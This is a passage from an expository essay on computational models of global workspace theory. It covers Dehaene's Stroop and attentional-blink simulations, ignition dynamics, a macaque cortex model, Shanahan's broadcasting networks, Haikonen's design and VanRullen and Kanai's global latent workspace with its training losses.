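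Their network has four input units for colour words, four input units for ink colours and four units for the names it can give as answers. Each unit stands for about 100 neurons. Every word and ink unit connects directly to the unit for the matching name. The connections from the word units are stronger because people read words more often than they name colours. The workspace units connect to all of these at random, but in patches, so a workspace region that receives signals from certain processor units is likely to send signals back to them.

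The activity of an excitatory unit, *S*, is

*S* = σ(*A* × *F*(*D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *A* is the total input from everything except higher levels, and *D* is the total input descending from higher levels such as the workspace. The function *F* equals 1 when *D* is zero, rises towards 2 when *D* is strongly positive, and falls towards 0 when *D* is strongly negative. The descending signal therefore amplifies or weakens the input the unit is already receiving from elsewhere.

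Suppose the word "green" gives its unit an input of 2 while the red ink gives its unit an input of 1. With no signal from the workspace, the word unit's activity is 0.88 and the ink unit's is 0.73, so the network would answer "green". If the workspace sets *F* to 0.2 for the word and 1.8 for the ink, the activities become 0.60 and 0.86, and the network can answer "red".

The simulation ran for 200 trials, and the researchers changed the task without warning after trial 20. Until then, the network named colours with no word to interfere, and the direct connections were enough. It could also read words aloud despite a conflicting ink colour without using the workspace. After the change, the researchers presented conflicting words and rewarded the network only for naming the ink colour. At first it kept reading the words and made a series of errors.

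An error in this network raises vigilance, a signal that makes all workspace units easier to activate, and temporarily weakens the connections between workspace units that are active together. A correct answer reduces vigilance by a tenth, while an error moves it halfway to its maximum of 1. For example, an error raises vigilance from 0.2 to 0.6, and it then takes about ten correct answers to bring it back to 0.2. Weakening the connections breaks up the workspace pattern that led to the error, so another can replace it.

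The workspace tried different patterns for about 30 trials before settling on one that amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units. Any lapse in this pattern immediately led to an error. With practice, the direct connections from ink to name grew stronger and those from word to name grew weaker, until the network could do the task with its workspace inactive, as in Baars's example of Hearsay and Harpy. The workspace became necessary again, even for plain colour naming, when the network had to answer after the colour had disappeared.

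Dehaene and colleagues compared this behaviour with brain-imaging studies, most of them by other groups. Like the workspace units, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate are active in effortful tasks, become less active with practice, and become more active again when something new happens.

The information that the ink is red travels from the ink unit to the name "red" along their direct connection. The successful workspace pattern stays active between trials even though the ink may change, so it works more like an instruction to attend to the ink than a representation of redness. *Apophatic science* (2021), a critique of how researchers use models of consciousness, similarly describes the workspace as a forum where reward and vigilance signals meet the input. It credits the simulation with showing that a network can learn the Stroop task without explicit rules. It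 also says Dehaene infers that the model is conscious from the fact that it implements the theory. The 1998 paper makes a weaker claim, that the simulation covers features of effortful tasks, not the whole of a conscious workspace.

### Ignition in one equation

The Stroop network's workspace switches abruptly between patterns, and it can keep a pattern going without input. Both properties depend on recurrent excitation, in which active cells excite one another. A single population of cells that excites itself is enough to show how this works:

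*τ* d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *f*(*w r* + *I* − *θ*)

The population's activity, *r*, runs from 0 (silent) to 1 (fully active). *I* is the input from outside, *w* is how strongly the population excites itself, *θ* is the total input needed to make the cells fire, and *τ* sets how quickly they respond. The function *f* turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves those in between alone. The term −*r* makes activity die away unless something maintains it.

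Let *w* = 2, *θ* = 0.3 and *τ* = 25 milliseconds, with no outside input. Activity holds steady where *f*(2*r* − 0.3) equals *r*, at 0, 0.3 and 1. The steady state at 0.3 is unstable. At 0.31 the population drives itself towards 0.32, and at 0.29 towards 0.28, so any small departure grows. The population therefore has two stable states, silent and fully active, and 0.3 is the threshold between them.

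Now give a silent population some input for 50 milliseconds and then remove it:

| Input, *I* | Activity when the input stops | Activity 200 ms later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Raising the input by 3%, from 0.34 to 0.35, makes the population become fully active and stay that way instead of falling silent. While the input is on, silence is no longer a steady state, because even a silent population now receives more than 0.3. The population therefore moves towards full activity, the only steady state left. If its activity passes 0.3 before the input stops, it keeps rising without the input. Such a change in the number or stability of steady states is called a *bifurcation*. Ignition is the same kind of event in a network of populations that excite one another across long distances.

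All of this requires strong self-excitation. With *w* = 1.2, the fully active state disappears and the population always falls silent once the input ends.

The table also shows that the population loses information about the strength of its input. Inputs of 0.35 and 0.45 differ considerably, and the population's activity still reflects the difference when they stop, but not 200 milliseconds later. If the input stands for the brightness of the red cup, an ignited population of this kind indicates that there was a cup bright enough to cross the threshold, but not how bright it was.

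Modelling competition requires one more term, for inhibition between populations. Suppose a second, identical population is already fully active and inhibits the first with a strength of 0.5. The first then responds only to inputs above 0.8, so an input of 0.35, which would otherwise have been enough, has no effect until the second population's activity falls far enough.

### The attentional blink

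Something very similar seems to happen when people watch a rapid stream of images for two targets. If the second target comes within about 400 milliseconds of the first, they often miss it, which psychologists call the attentional blink. In a lecture in March, Dehaene (2026) stressed that the blink occurs only if people consciously see the first target, though they need not do anything with it. When the first target is so faint that people see it only some of the time, they miss the second more often only on trials when they see the first. This is what one would expect if the ignited state itself blocks the second target.

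Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux simulated the blink in 2003 in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data during conscious perception*. *The Neuronal Workspace Model* (Changeux and Dehaene, 2008) describes the network in detail. The network is far more physiologically detailed than the Stroop model, and its cells fire individual spikes and receive several kinds of chemical signal. The cells form columns, each with 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons arranged in three layers of cortex and a matching piece of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

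The columns form a hierarchy of four levels, A to D. Each target has its own areas at levels A and B, while both targets share levels C and D. Ascending signals act through fast AMPA receptors and go only to the next level up. Descending signals act through slow NMDA receptors and can skip levels. They take 8 milliseconds to drop one level and 14 to go from D to A. Descending connections reach every column in the lower areas, but the strongest go to columns that code for the same target.

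The researchers varied the interval between the two targets. The first target's activity climbed to level D, feedback from level D reinforced it at every level, and the network ignited. If the second target arrived during that time, it activated its own areas at levels A and B as usual. But at the levels both targets share, the first target's cells inhibited the second's, so the second target's activity received no feedback to sustain it and died out. With a longer interval, the second target also ignited the network.

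The outcome for the second target was all or nothing, with hardly any trials in between. The researchers then tested this prediction on people, who used a finely graded scale to rate how clearly they had seen the second target. During the blink, the ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale. If the targets had merely become fainter, many ratings should have fallen in the middle.

Dehaene's March lecture extends the explanation to the psychological refractory period, in which people respond late to a second stimulus because they are still busy with the first. On this account, sensory areas hold the second stimulus as a temporary pattern, which ignites late if it lasts until the workspace is free. If the pattern collapses before then, the person never sees the stimulus.

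Ignition doesn't require a stimulus. In a follow-up simulation built from similar columns, *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) raised the general level of arousal. Above a precise threshold, the network started to oscillate spontaneously, and one of many possible coherent states would sometimes ignite. While that state lasted, it could keep outside stimuli from getting through. Dehaene and Changeux offer this as a model of inattentional blindness, in which people whose attention is elsewhere fail to notice something in plain view, such as a gorilla.

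The blink model is good evidence that feedback and competition can produce all-or-none access, but it is a weaker model of broadcast. Changeux and Dehaene explain that the highest area is supposed to contact the rest of the workspace, which the simulation leaves out. A target that ignites therefore gains control of a four-level visual hierarchy, but the simulation has no memory, speech or planning that could use it. The Stroop model includes a response, but only naming. The two lines of work stayed separate because Changeux and Dehaene found it impossible to simulate whole tasks like Stroop with detailed spiking neurons.

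### Forty areas of macaque cortex

Researchers can now use measurements to fill in much of the missing cortex. Anatomists inject an area with a tracer, which the ends of axons take up and carry back to their cell bodies. They then count the labelled cells in other areas to estimate how strongly each area projects to the injected one. Earlier models based on such data could carry a signal from V1 to frontal and parietal cortex, but the signal did not persist there.

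*A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025), by Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues including Dehaene and Sergent, simulates 40 areas of macaque cortex with measured connections between them. Each area has two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population. The researchers injected a current of 200, 250 or 300 picoamperes into one excitatory population in V1 for 50 milliseconds and added random noise. They counted the stimulus as detected if prefrontal area 9/46d was still firing at more than 15 spikes a second late in the trial.

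Activity in V1 rose roughly in proportion to the current and soon returned to baseline, whether or not the network detected the stimulus. From V1 the signal passed to visual areas V2 and V4 and to the parietal area LIP. On some trials, a large network of prefrontal, posterior parietal and some temporal areas then became active at about 200 milliseconds and stayed active at about 40 spikes a second. On the other trials, those areas returned to 5 spikes a second or fewer. When the current was near the threshold, only the noise determined whether they stayed active. Stronger currents made detection more likely, but they didn't affect how active area 9/46d was once it had ignited. The model therefore loses information about the current's strength, as the one-population example does.

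To explain the switch, Klatzmann and colleagues reduced the model to one excitatory and one inhibitory population. The reduced model has two stable states with an unstable one between them, and a stimulus can temporarily remove all but the active state. They had tuned the full model so that area 9/46d would behave this way. About 17 areas did, and the measured connections determined which ones. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021), by Sergent and colleagues, reports a similar split between two outcomes in recordings of people listening for faint sounds.

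In the model, connections going up the cortical hierarchy needed a different mix of receptors from those going down. AMPA currents decay in about 2 milliseconds and NMDA currents in about 60. Upward connections had to excite their targets, mainly through AMPA receptors, or the signal didn't reach frontal cortex fast enough. Downward connections needed a larger share of NMDA receptors and had to reach inhibitory as well as excitatory cells. With other combinations, either the whole cortex, including V1, stayed active after a stimulus or none of it did.

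Connections within each area also mattered. When NMDA receptors accounted for 80% of local excitation, the frontal and parietal areas settled at a realistic 40 spikes a second. At 20% they reached 173 spikes a second, which is far too high, and at 100% they couldn't stay active.

The model yielded a surprising prediction from these requirements, that the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors should be lower in association areas than in sensory ones. This is because sensory areas receive a lot of feedback, which relies more on NMDA. The researchers checked the prediction against receptor measurements from macaque cortex and found a strong correlation in the predicted direction (*r* = −0.81). When they put the measured receptor densities into the model, it still ignited.

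This is impressive support for the mechanism, since nobody had fitted the original model to the receptor data, but it does not directly support the claim that ignition is conscious access. Klatzmann and colleagues note that their model could still explain the activity if that claim were false. The model omits the distinct layers of the cortex, the time signals take to travel along axons, and everything outside the cortex, including the thalamus, which the blink model included.

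### What the simulated ignition carries

In the macaque model, a red cup could be represented by at most one of the two excitatory populations in each area. The second population could represent something else, such as a blue plate, and the long-range connections would keep the two apart, because population 1 in one area excites only population 1 in the others. After ignition, someone recording from any active area could tell cup from plate, so information would have spread, but only one bit of it. The researchers didn't test this, since they always stimulated the same population. They trained classifiers on the other areas to tell whether 9/46d would ignite, meaning whether the network had detected the stimulus, not which stimulus it was.

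The blink model also codes its two targets by which columns fire, and the Stroop model has four words and four ink colors. No group of cells in any of these networks stands for the cup's handle, its outline, or the position of the handle relative to the rim. There is no locking either, because none of the networks simulates eye movements. The simulations therefore give a good account of how activity spreads and how the brain might select one thing at a time, but they can't show whether a depiction would be preserved as it spread.

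More cells would allow more content. A workspace that can hold any one of 1,000 patterns could convey about 10 bits, and a combination of many cells could in principle represent a whole scene. But each pattern has to sustain itself, so the connections must already support it. An unfamiliar cup might then ignite the pattern for a familiar one, as in Aleksander's three-cell loop. Brightness is a problem for the same reason. We can see that one cup is brighter than another, so either different cells ignite for different brightnesses, or the brightness is represented somewhere that doesn't ignite.

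Changeux and Dehaene suggest something close to the second option when they write that the pattern of processor neurons that the workspace mobilises "defines the actual subjective content of conscious perception". If so, the detailed depiction of the cup could stay in visual cortex while workspace neurons amplify it and link it to speech or action, making the cup available like a message on Baars's blackboard.

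This would require the detail to last in visual cortex for as long as the person is conscious of it, and the models differ on whether it does. In the blink model, the strongest feedback excites the columns that code for the same target, which helps to keep them active. In the macaque model, feedback from the ignited areas tends to inhibit the areas below, and V1 returns to baseline well before the frontal areas peak. Klatzmann and colleagues think that sustained activity in early visual areas may be unnecessary in many experiments because the tasks don't require fine detail. Someone judging the exact curve of a handle might need V1 for longer than someone who only has to detect a flash.

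## Shanahan's networks, in which a pattern is copied between areas

Dehaene's simulated workspaces carry too little content to show whether a depiction could remain intact when broadcast. Shanahan built workspaces that carry patterns made up of many cells, and the same pattern appears in several areas. These networks are the closest existing example of a detailed pattern being broadcast, though how close depends on what the patterns represent and why the copies match.

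### A robot that rehearses its turns

In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) combines Baars's global workspace theory with the hypothesis that thinking is internally simulated interaction with the world. The simulation hypothesis could explain what conscious thoughts are about, and the workspace could explain what distinguishes them from unconscious processing.

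The resulting network controls a simulated two-wheeled robot. A green cylinder stands in front of the robot, a red one to its right and a blue one to its left. The robot's camera has a narrow field of view and captures only the cylinder straight ahead. The robot can roll forwards, turn left or turn right.

One loop through the network is purely reactive. Three motor areas receive the camera image, and each can produce a candidate action with a certain *salience*, or urgency. A component based on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, selects the most salient candidate but blocks it until its salience passes a threshold.

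During the veto, a second loop simulates what the action would lead to. The workspace takes in the camera image and broadcasts it to three association areas. Each of these drives a partner area that has learned what the robot would see after a particular action. The predicted images compete, and the winner enters the workspace and is broadcast in its turn. Meanwhile a counterpart of the amygdala, which associates situations with threat or reward, raises or lowers the salience of the selected action according to the image in the workspace. A typical run went as follows:

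| Update cycle | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The green cylinder comes into view |
| 4 | Turning right is the most salient action, but the veto is on |
| 7 | The workspace broadcasts the green image |
| 8 | The image of the red cylinder replaces it in the workspace |
| 11–13 | "Punish" neurons fire, turning right loses salience, and turning left takes the lead |
| 14–16 | The green image returns and the workspace broadcasts it again |
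| 20 | The image of the blue cylinder is in the workspace, and "reward" neurons fire |
| 22–23 | The veto ends and the robot turns left until it sees the blue cylinder |

The episode took about 17 seconds on a desktop computer. Before the run, a training script had taught the network which actions to favour, what it would see after each turn, and that red was bad and blue was good. The robot used these learned associations to override the action it first favoured, but it hadn't worked them out on its own.

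Shanahan built the network with the Neural Representation Modeller, a tool from Aleksander's group, and its almost 40,000 neurons are of the same RAM-based kind as Aleksander's. Unlike Aleksander's, though, a neuron in this network outputs 0, which stands for silence, instead of guessing when an input is too unlike anything it has learned.

The workspace states are also image-like. The camera produces an image of 64 by 64 points, and each of the two visual buffers has a cell for every point. The workspace and the association areas are two-dimensional maps with the same layout. Shanahan chose this format over language-like symbols because a map shows distance, size, shape and location directly, whereas a program that reasons with symbols has to compute them. When the robot considers turning right, something like a picture of the red cylinder forms in its workspace.

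### Measuring the copies

To find out whether the association areas really received what the workspace broadcast, Shanahan ran the inner loop with no camera input, after teaching it arbitrary associations between coloured shapes. He then compared the maps by their *mutual information*, which measures how well one can predict the state of one thing from the state of another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

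In the simplest application to two maps, *x* is the output of a cell in the workspace and *y* is the output of the cell at the same position in an association area. The probabilities are the proportions of positions with each output or pair of outputs, and the sum runs over all pairs of outputs. Suppose half the workspace cells are on and half off. An exact copy scores 1 bit, a copy with a random tenth of its cells wrong scores 0.53, and an unrelated pattern scores about 0. A high score does not guarantee that two maps look the same, because a photographic negative, which predicts the original perfectly, also scores 1.

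The network moved through a series of stable states separated by short bursts of change. The scores peaked during the stable periods, as the association areas settled into patterns similar to the one in the workspace. But in the run that Shanahan plotted, the three areas never all peaked at once. Each area could settle only into patterns it had learned, and an area with no pattern close to the broadcast one went quiet.

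Copying in this network is therefore a lot like recognition, and it has the same weakness as Aleksander's three-cell loop. The broadcast would preserve the picture format, but it might turn a picture of a chipped cup into a picture of an ordinary one.

Shanahan writes that the architecture respects all five of Aleksander's axioms, but it probably does not meet the first. Each cell in the maps responds to a place in the camera's view, and nothing in the visual circuit combines that place with the direction the robot is facing. The network has learned that turning right would bring the red cylinder into view, so it has some information about where the cylinder is, but that information lies in the association between one picture and the next. The broadcast picture of the cylinder would be the same if the cylinder stood on the left, so the workspace broadcasts an image without locking.

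### Copying without recognition

Shanahan's next model, in *A Spiking Neuron Model of Cortical Broadcast and Competition* (2008), has neurons that fire individual spikes, and its workspace can copy a pattern without having learned it. The workspace consists of five nodes of 256 neurons each. The nodes stand for widely separated regions of cortex. The connections between nodes are one-to-one, and each neuron excites two others elsewhere in the workspace. Suppose neurons 130, 141 and 187 fire in the first node. Their spikes make the corresponding neurons fire in other nodes, which pass the pattern on until it returns to the first node. The pattern then keeps circulating, or *reverberating*, after the input stops.

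New patterns come from three populations of neurons outside the workspace, which exchange signals with it through access areas. Shanahan trained these populations by strengthening or weakening their connections according to the order in which neurons fired. After training, each population responds to a certain pattern in the workspace by producing a different one, which may then enter the workspace. When it does, the extra activity excites a pool of inhibitory neurons, which help to clear out the old pattern. When two populations respond at once, they inhibit each other, and feedback from the workspace amplifies their activity.

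Shanahan had to tune the network to make this work well. In the original 36 trials, patterns tended to fade even when nothing displaced them, and the loser of each competition always came back later and took over the workspace (Shanahan, 2007, *Supplementary Note on "A Spiking Neuron Model of Cortical Broadcast and Competition"*). He increased both excitation and inhibition and ran another 36 trials. Patterns now lasted until a new one arrived, and in several trials the winner shut out its rival almost completely. The neurons also fired in synchrony much more than before, which Shanahan suspects is an artefact of the regular wiring.

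Connor and Shanahan (2010), in *A computational model of a global neuronal workspace with stochastic connections*, replaced much of that regular wiring with random connections. Their workspace has 1,280 excitatory and 320 inhibitory neurons. The excitatory neurons sit on an imaginary ring, and a program links them into loops of about five, in which A excites B, B excites C, and so on until E excites A. Linked neurons must be more than 192 places apart on the ring, so most loops have a member in every part of the workspace where a specialist area might connect. A pattern is a set of active loops. Each pattern in the tests used 37 of the 256 to 260 loops.

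The timing of the spikes matters for two reasons. The first has to do with how a neuron recovers. Connor and Shanahan use a standard simplified model:

d*v*/d*t* = 0.04*v*² + 5*v* + 140 − *u* + *I*

d*u*/d*t* = *a*(*bv* − *u*)

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, *I* is its input, and *u* is a recovery variable that holds the voltage down. The constants *a* and *b* determine how *u* changes. When *v* reaches 30, the neuron fires, its voltage drops, and *u* jumps, which makes it harder for the neuron to fire again immediately. Spikes in the workspace take 5 or 6 milliseconds to get from one neuron to the next, so travelling round a loop of five takes at least 25 to 30 milliseconds. With shorter delays, spikes arrived before the neurons had recovered, and the patterns did not reliably reverberate. Delays of up to 20 milliseconds worked just as well.

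The delays also need to be similar. If one fibre took 5 milliseconds and its neighbour took 20, two neurons that fired together at one end would make their targets fire 15 milliseconds apart. Connor and Shanahan therefore allow only a small spread of delays between the workspace and the specialist areas, so that copying a pattern preserves the relative timing of the spikes as well as which neurons fire.

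They measure how well a pattern survives mainly by counting its loops that are still active. With no inhibition and strong enough connections, all 37 stay active. But the workspace needs inhibition for a new pattern to replace an old one, and inhibition switches off loops at random. A loop that has stopped cannot restart without a new stimulus. Each loop runs through the whole workspace, so when one stops, every copy of the pattern loses the same part.

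No level of inhibition worked well after a single pulse of input. With enough inhibition for patterns to compete, more than half the loops in a pattern often became inactive within a few hundred milliseconds. With less inhibition, the old and new patterns tended to share the workspace. Connor and Shanahan got better results when they repeated the pulse every 10 milliseconds for 160 milliseconds. More than 27 of the 37 loops then stayed active for as long as the pulses continued, and the second pattern consistently won the competition. This workspace holds a copy best while the source is still driving it, so it would be a poor substitute for visual cortex if visual cortex stopped responding to the cup.

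Patterns with more detail would probably survive less well. Two patterns of 37 loops presented together faded just as a single pattern of 74 did. When the researchers presented two patterns at different times, about as much activity survived in total as had survived from one. If there is a fixed limit on how much activity can survive, a scene that needs twice as many active loops will lose a larger share of them.

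Even so, these networks avoid turning unfamiliar patterns into familiar ones, a problem that affects Aleksander's loop, the 2006 robot and a workspace that must ignite learned patterns. The loops do not excite one another, so any combination of them can reverberate, even one that is new to the network. The pattern for a cup with a chipped rim might lose some parts on its way through the workspace, but the network would not fill them in or turn the pattern into that of a familiar cup.

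### The connective core

In the 2006 paper, Shanahan compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network, and says that we should not expect to find it in any one part of the brain. He never thought of it as a container, and he and Baars later complained, in *Global Workspace Theory Emerges Unscathed*, that people confuse it with working memory. The simulations do not entirely fit this description, since the robot's workspace is a map that holds a picture for several cycles at a time.

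Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, proposes a kind of wiring that could broadcast content across the brain without being a container. It is a *small-world* network, in which most connections are local but a few long ones make it possible to get between any two points in a few steps. The network has clusters inside larger clusters, and a *connective core* links them. Influence and information funnel into the core from the whole network and fan out again. Because the core is a bottleneck, the broadcast states occur one after another, although each combines the results of many parallel processes.

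Small-world wiring is also plausible because, as brains grow, connecting every neuron to a fixed proportion of the others becomes impractical. A few long fibres can connect distant regions with much less wiring. Shanahan and Connor argue in *Modeling the Neural Basis of Cognitive Integration and Consciousness* that global broadcast is likely to emerge in such a network.

In the 2010 book, no single place has to store the conscious content. The processes dealing with the current situation form a coalition, and the brain stays in one coalition for a while before moving to another. The core passes information about the situation to the processes and allows any of them to become coupled, including ones that have never worked together. Shanahan argues in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* that these unanticipated coalitions let an animal recombine parts of its existing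 behaviour into new behaviour.

If someone wants to prop a door open and notices the red cup, the coalition might include the visual areas that depict the cup, the motor areas that prepare to grasp it, and whatever processes judge how heavy it is. None of these has to contain what the others contain. Shanahan describes internal simulation as coupled activity in sensory and motor regions, not "some sort of movie that is played in the head". Two regions are coupled if each affects what the other does, which doesn't require them to have the same pattern. The theory in the book could therefore be true even if the detailed depiction of the cup existed only in visual cortex.

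The anatomy cannot show whether the pattern leaves the area where it formed. A well-connected core would explain how activity could reach most of the brain quickly, but it could carry a detailed pattern, a short code, or the kind of redundant signal that Kanai's test is designed to detect.

### Haikonen's direct links

The engineer Pentti Haikonen set out a rival design in 2003 and also developed microchips as a step towards building it. The design has a separate module for each sense and no central workspace. The modules send signals directly to one another through associative links learned from experience.

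A module represents a thing by a set of signals, each of which stands for a feature. Suppose the visual module has signals for redness, roundness and a handle, and the auditory module has signals for the sounds in the word "cup". When a child sees cups and hears the word, the links between signals that occur together become stronger. A visual neuron with inputs *s*ᵢ and link strengths *w*ᵢ can then fire without any cup in view if

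Σ *w*ᵢ *s*ᵢ > *θ*

where *θ* is the neuron's threshold. Hearing "cup" will reliably activate the handle signal if nearly all the cups had handles, but perhaps not the redness signal. Feedback within the visual module lets it treat the evoked features much as it would treat seen ones, which is how Haikonen explains imagination.

So the auditory module can make the visual module depict a cup, and the visual module can prompt the word, without a picture passing between them. Each module works in its own format, and the links translate between the two. But the links can translate only what has gone together in the past, so the word can call up only a typical cup.

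For Haikonen, a content is conscious when the modules work on it in unison and can report and remember it, so it does not have to enter any special place. This avoids a difficulty for a central workspace, which needs a message that every process can read. However, broad agreement between modules then has to arise from the links themselves. In Shanahan's networks, inhibition in the workspace favours one pattern at a time. Haikonen needs some other way to stop the visual module from processing the cup while the auditory module processes a conversation about trains. People often do something like this, though, so a theory that made it impossible would impose too much unity.

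Wiring is the more serious problem. Linking *n* modules directly to each other in both directions takes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way links, whereas linking them all to a common core takes 2*n*. For ten modules, that is 90 links against 20. Shanahan once imagined a future robot with 100,000 cortical regions, which would need about ten billion direct links or 200,000 through a core. Haikonen could reply that most pairs of modules don't need to exchange information, and that a message can go through an intermediate module when necessary. But leaving out links means deciding in advance which modules might need to work together, and the case for broadcasting was that nobody can know this. If one module becomes the usual intermediary, it will start to resemble a connective core.

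### Why the copies match

Copying works in the spiking networks because of how the modellers arranged the connections. Neuron 141 in one node drives neuron 141 in another without interference. The random wiring used in 2010 does not change this, since each neuron still belongs to exactly one loop and the loops never excite each other. Connor and Shanahan impose these restrictions so that a pattern does not "smear across other possible states". They present the model as one of many possible workspaces and suggest that the human brain may be another.

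Unlike the areas in these networks, cortical areas differ in size, in their mix of cells and in what those cells respond to. A cell in V1 may respond to a short edge at one place in the visual field, while a cell in prefrontal cortex may respond to a category of object in one task and to a rule in another. There is no reason to expect prefrontal cortex to contain a counterpart for each cell in V1. A pyramidal cell also typically contacts thousands of others and receives input from thousands, so patterns that start out separate will usually mix. The simulations show that a network with dedicated connections between matching cells can broadcast a detailed pattern, but they provide little evidence that the cortex does so.

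If the brain did have such lines, the broadcast would preserve locking. Suppose a visual cell fires only for things 13 degrees to the right of straight ahead. A distant cell that fires whenever the visual cell does will also fire only for things at 13 degrees, even though it receives no signals from the eye muscles. To use this, a receiving process would still have to learn what the cell's firing means, for instance by finding that reaching in a certain direction tends to succeed when the cell fires.

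In the 2006 robot, neighbouring cells stand for neighbouring points, but in the spiking workspace a loop's position in the numbering has no meaning. Connor and Shanahan group the active loops together only to make their plots easier to read, and shuffling the numbers would not change how the network behaves. The network would copy a depiction or a bar code equally well, so a successful copy is not evidence that a workspace uses the spatial relations in the pattern it copies.

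Areas could share content without having matching cells if the connections between them translated it. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (2020) describes a workspace of this kind, for tasks such as adding 2 to a digit and then comparing the result with 5. It uses *semantic pointers*, lists of numbers that represent content in compressed form. Two populations can represent the same list with quite different firing patterns if the connections between them decode the list from one and encode it in the other. An area could then receive information about the cup without containing a second copy of visual cortex. But the compression may discard the curve of the handle, and the connections can translate only once they have been set correctly.

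## Networks trained to translate between the senses through a shared space

When brain areas or computer modules use different codes, a broadcast is useless unless each receiver can decode it. Shanahan's spiking networks avoid this problem because their nodes are identical. Vision and language networks each develop their own code during training, so engineers who want to connect them can't rely on identical nodes. Some have therefore also trained translators between the codes, and their systems can be used to measure how much of an image gets through a workspace.

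The codes are usually short lists of numbers. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to compress a picture into such a list and rebuild the picture from it. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers to store. If every image shows one simple shape on a black background, a dozen numbers may be enough to rebuild each image fairly well. The list is the picture's *latent vector*, and the possible lists make up the network's *latent space*. Similar pictures tend to have nearby vectors.

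### The global latent workspace

In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) proposed connecting trained networks through an additional latent space, the *global latent workspace*. Each module gets an encoder that turns its latent vectors into workspace vectors and a decoder that does the reverse. As with Shanahan's connective core, this takes far fewer links than connecting every pair of modules directly.

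The workspace should be about as large as one module's latent space, or somewhat larger, but much smaller than all of them together, so that the modules have to compete for it. In the proposal, the workspace emits a *query*, a vector that reflects the current task, and each module has a *key*. A module whose key matches the query gets access to the workspace. A very salient input, such as a sudden loud noise, has a "master key" that matches the query whatever the task.

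Suppose the visual module's vector for the red cup enters the workspace. The workspace translates it into the codes of all the other modules, producing one vector for the word "cup" and another for a reaching movement. These translations are held in internal copies of the modules' latent spaces, and a module acts on its translation only while it is connected to the workspace, so the person can have the word ready without saying it. Translation spreads information about the cup, making it available to every module, without copying the visual pattern into the language network.

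VanRullen and Kanai took their training method from machine translation. The words for "cat" and "dog" lie close together in the latent space of any language, and the word for "machine" lies further off, so a program can partly align two languages from the geometry alone. It can also translate a sentence into the other language and back, then check that the result matches the original, a requirement called *cycle consistency*. Cycle consistency suits a workspace because many modules have few experiences in common. For example, VanRullen and Kanai point out that no particular smell goes with a given position in a video game.

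### Four losses

Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a version with two modules, vision and language. Let *x* be the latent vector of an image and *y* the latent vector of its description. The encoders *e*ᵥ and *e*ₜ map vision and text vectors into the workspace, and the decoders *d*ᵥ and *d*ₜ map them back out. Training adjusts all four to reduce a weighted sum of *losses*, numbers that measure different kinds of error. Below, ‖*a* − *b*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of *a* and *b*.

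- *Alignment.* An image and its description should have nearly the same workspace vector. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the cosine of the angle between *e*ᵥ(*x*ᵢ) and *e*ₜ(*y*ⱼ), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss for image *i* is −log [exp(*c*ᵢᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ᵢⱼ/*T*)], where *T* is a constant. It is small when the image is much closer to its own description than to the others. This loss comes from CLIP, a well-known model that matches images with captions.
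- *Translation.* Each vector should turn into its partner: ½‖*d*ₜ(*e*ᵥ(*x*)) − *y*‖² + ½‖*d*ᵥ(*e*ₜ(*y*)) − *x*‖².
- *Demi-cycle consistency.* A vector that enters the workspace and returns to its own module should be unchanged: ½‖*d*ᵥ(*e*ᵥ(*x*)) − *x*‖² + ½‖*d*ₜ(*e*ₜ(*y*)) − *y*‖².
- *Cycle consistency.* A vector that goes to the other module and back should also be unchanged. For vision, the error is ‖*d*ᵥ(*e*ₜ(*d*ₜ(*e*ᵥ(*x*)))) − *x*‖², and the loss averages this with the corresponding error for language.

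Alignment and translation require matched pairs of images and descriptions, but a network can reduce the two cycle losses using unpaired images and descriptions.

An example shows why it needs both kinds. Say the vision module codes the red cup as (−0.8, 0.9), where the first number is position (negative means left) and the second is redness. The language module codes "a red cup on the left" as (0.9, 0.8), with redness first and leftness second. If the language module received the vision vector unchanged, it would use the position value, −0.8, as the redness.

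Suppose the vision encoder swaps its two numbers and the language encoder reverses the sign of its second number. Both then produce the workspace vector (0.9, −0.8), and the decoders undo these steps. The table compares this network with one whose language encoder and decoder both leave the sign unchanged.

| | Correct translators | Sign left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Image translated into language | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.9, −0.8) |
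| Demi-cycle loss | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle loss | 0 | 0 |
| Translation loss | 0 | 2.56 |
| Cosine between image and description | 1 | 0.12 |

The second network describes a cup on the left as being on the right, yet every round trip returns exactly the original input. A single matched pair is enough to reveal the mistake. Devillers and colleagues make the same point about pairing the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Under any one-to-one pairing, a round trip returns each letter to itself, but two correct examples are enough to determine the third pair.

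The losses can also conflict. Suppose the vision code has a third number, 0.4, for the direction of the cup's handle, and the language module has no term for it. If the workspace has room for a third number, the vision encoder can send (0.9, −0.8, 0.4). This lowers the demi-cycle loss, because the vision module can then rebuild its own vector exactly. But it raises the alignment loss, because the description yields only (0.9, −0.8, 0), and the cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.95. Whether the handle's direction enters the workspace therefore depends partly on how the designers weight the losses. Devillers and colleagues found that equal weights for translation and the two cycle losses, with a much lower weight for alignment, worked in most of their experiments.

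### Learning from few matched pairs

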